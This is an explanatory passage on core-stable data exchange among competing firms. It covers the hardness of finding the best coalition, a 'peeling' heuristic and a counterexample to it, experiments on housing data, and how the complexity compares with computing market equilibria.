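For markets where all customers choose the most accurate firm, the existence proof in *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* constructs a core-stable exchange from the coalition that can secure the largest market share per member. Finding that coalition is APX-hard, so efficient algorithms cannot get arbitrarily close to the best value unless P = NP. The paper shows this using minimum vertex cover, the problem of choosing the fewest points in a network so that every link touches a chosen point. In the market it constructs, the best coalition consists of such a set plus two other firms. This hardness result applies only to the coalition used in the proof, and some other core-stable exchange might be easier to find.

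Tang and colleagues therefore propose a simpler method, which they call peeling. They look for the smallest coalition that can give every member higher accuracy than any coalition of outsiders could give all its members. A member would leave only for a smaller coalition that also meets this condition, and there is none.

Peeling starts with all the firms. It calculates the lowest accuracy in the group when its members share everything, and compares this with the best that a rival coalition could achieve. It then removes the least accurate firm and repeats, and finally returns the smallest winning group it found. The search for the best rival coalition also removes the weakest firm one at a time, and this search always gives the correct answer.

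With ten identical firms, peeling returns a core-stable group of six, because five partners would only tie with the other five firms. The group in the existence proof is the same size.

But peeling checks only the groups that remain after each removal, so it can miss a smaller winning group. Suppose firms 1 and 2 each gain 5 points of accuracy from the other's data and nothing from anyone else's, while firms 3, 4 and 5 gain 2 points from every dataset they receive. If all five share everything, firms 1 and 2 have an accuracy of 5 and the others have 8. Peeling removes firms 1 and 2 first, finds no smaller group that wins, and returns all five firms with a fifth of the market each. But if firms 1 and 2 left together, they would keep their accuracy of 5 while the other three fell to 4. Firms 1 and 2 would then have half the market each, so the result is not core-stable.

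Tang and colleagues tested peeling on the California Housing dataset, which has 20,640 records, each with eight features and a median house value. They divided the features into three sets and gave each firm some of the records with only one set of features. A firm needs all three sets to predict prices well, so its accuracy depends on whichever set it has least of, after weighting each set by how much it helps.

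| Test | Firms | Instances | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 12 to 30 | 3 runs per instance | under 0.015 seconds |
| Stability, weights estimated from the housing data | 12 | 30 | 100% core-stable |
| Stability, random weights | 12 | 200 | 89% core-stable |

The stability tests used only 12 firms, which can form 4,095 coalitions. Thirty firms can form more than a billion, and the tests do not show how often peeling would succeed at that size. Thirty successes in 30 instances is also limited evidence, since a method that fails 5% of the time would have a 21% chance of the same result. Peeling failed fairly often with random weights, which make firms differ more.

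Peeling is this fast only if a formula gives the accuracies. For 30 firms, it calculates about 5,000 accuracies if it reuses no results. If each required a minute of training, they would take almost three and a half days. That might be acceptable for a contract lasting several years, and a platform could reduce the time by estimating accuracies from smaller samples.

When customers respond gradually to accuracy, a core-stable exchange may not exist. Tang and colleagues therefore measured how close the full exchange comes to stability, again using 12 firms and accuracies based on the housing data. The smallest β for which the full exchange was β-stable rose as customers became more sensitive to accuracy, as in their theoretical results for identical firms.

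### Comparison with market equilibria

For ordinary goods, every competitive equilibrium is in the core, so finding an equilibrium also finds a stable exchange. Efficient algorithms can do this when utilities are linear. But the problem is PPAD-hard when the utility from each good rises in straight segments that get flatter as the amount increases, even if an agent's utility simply adds up across goods. Akrami and colleagues note that finding an approximate equilibrium is also PPAD-hard, even when the allowed error is a constant.

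| What to find | Conditions | Allowed error | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market equilibrium | Utilities add up across goods, with diminishing returns in straight segments | A constant | PPAD-hard |
| Core-stable data exchange with costs | Concave payoffs, convex costs | None | PPAD-hard |
| Reciprocal and nearly stable data exchange without costs | Utilities change gradually, and more data from one agent never raises another's credit | ε, with L/ε at most a power of n | In CLS |

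Finding a stable data exchange without sharing costs therefore seems easier than finding market prices, at least if small errors are acceptable. With sharing costs, both problems are PPAD-hard, but the result for markets is stronger because it also covers rough approximations. Song and colleagues expect more efficient algorithms for special cases, such as agents that estimate averages and have linear sharing costs, or markets with only a few types of agent.
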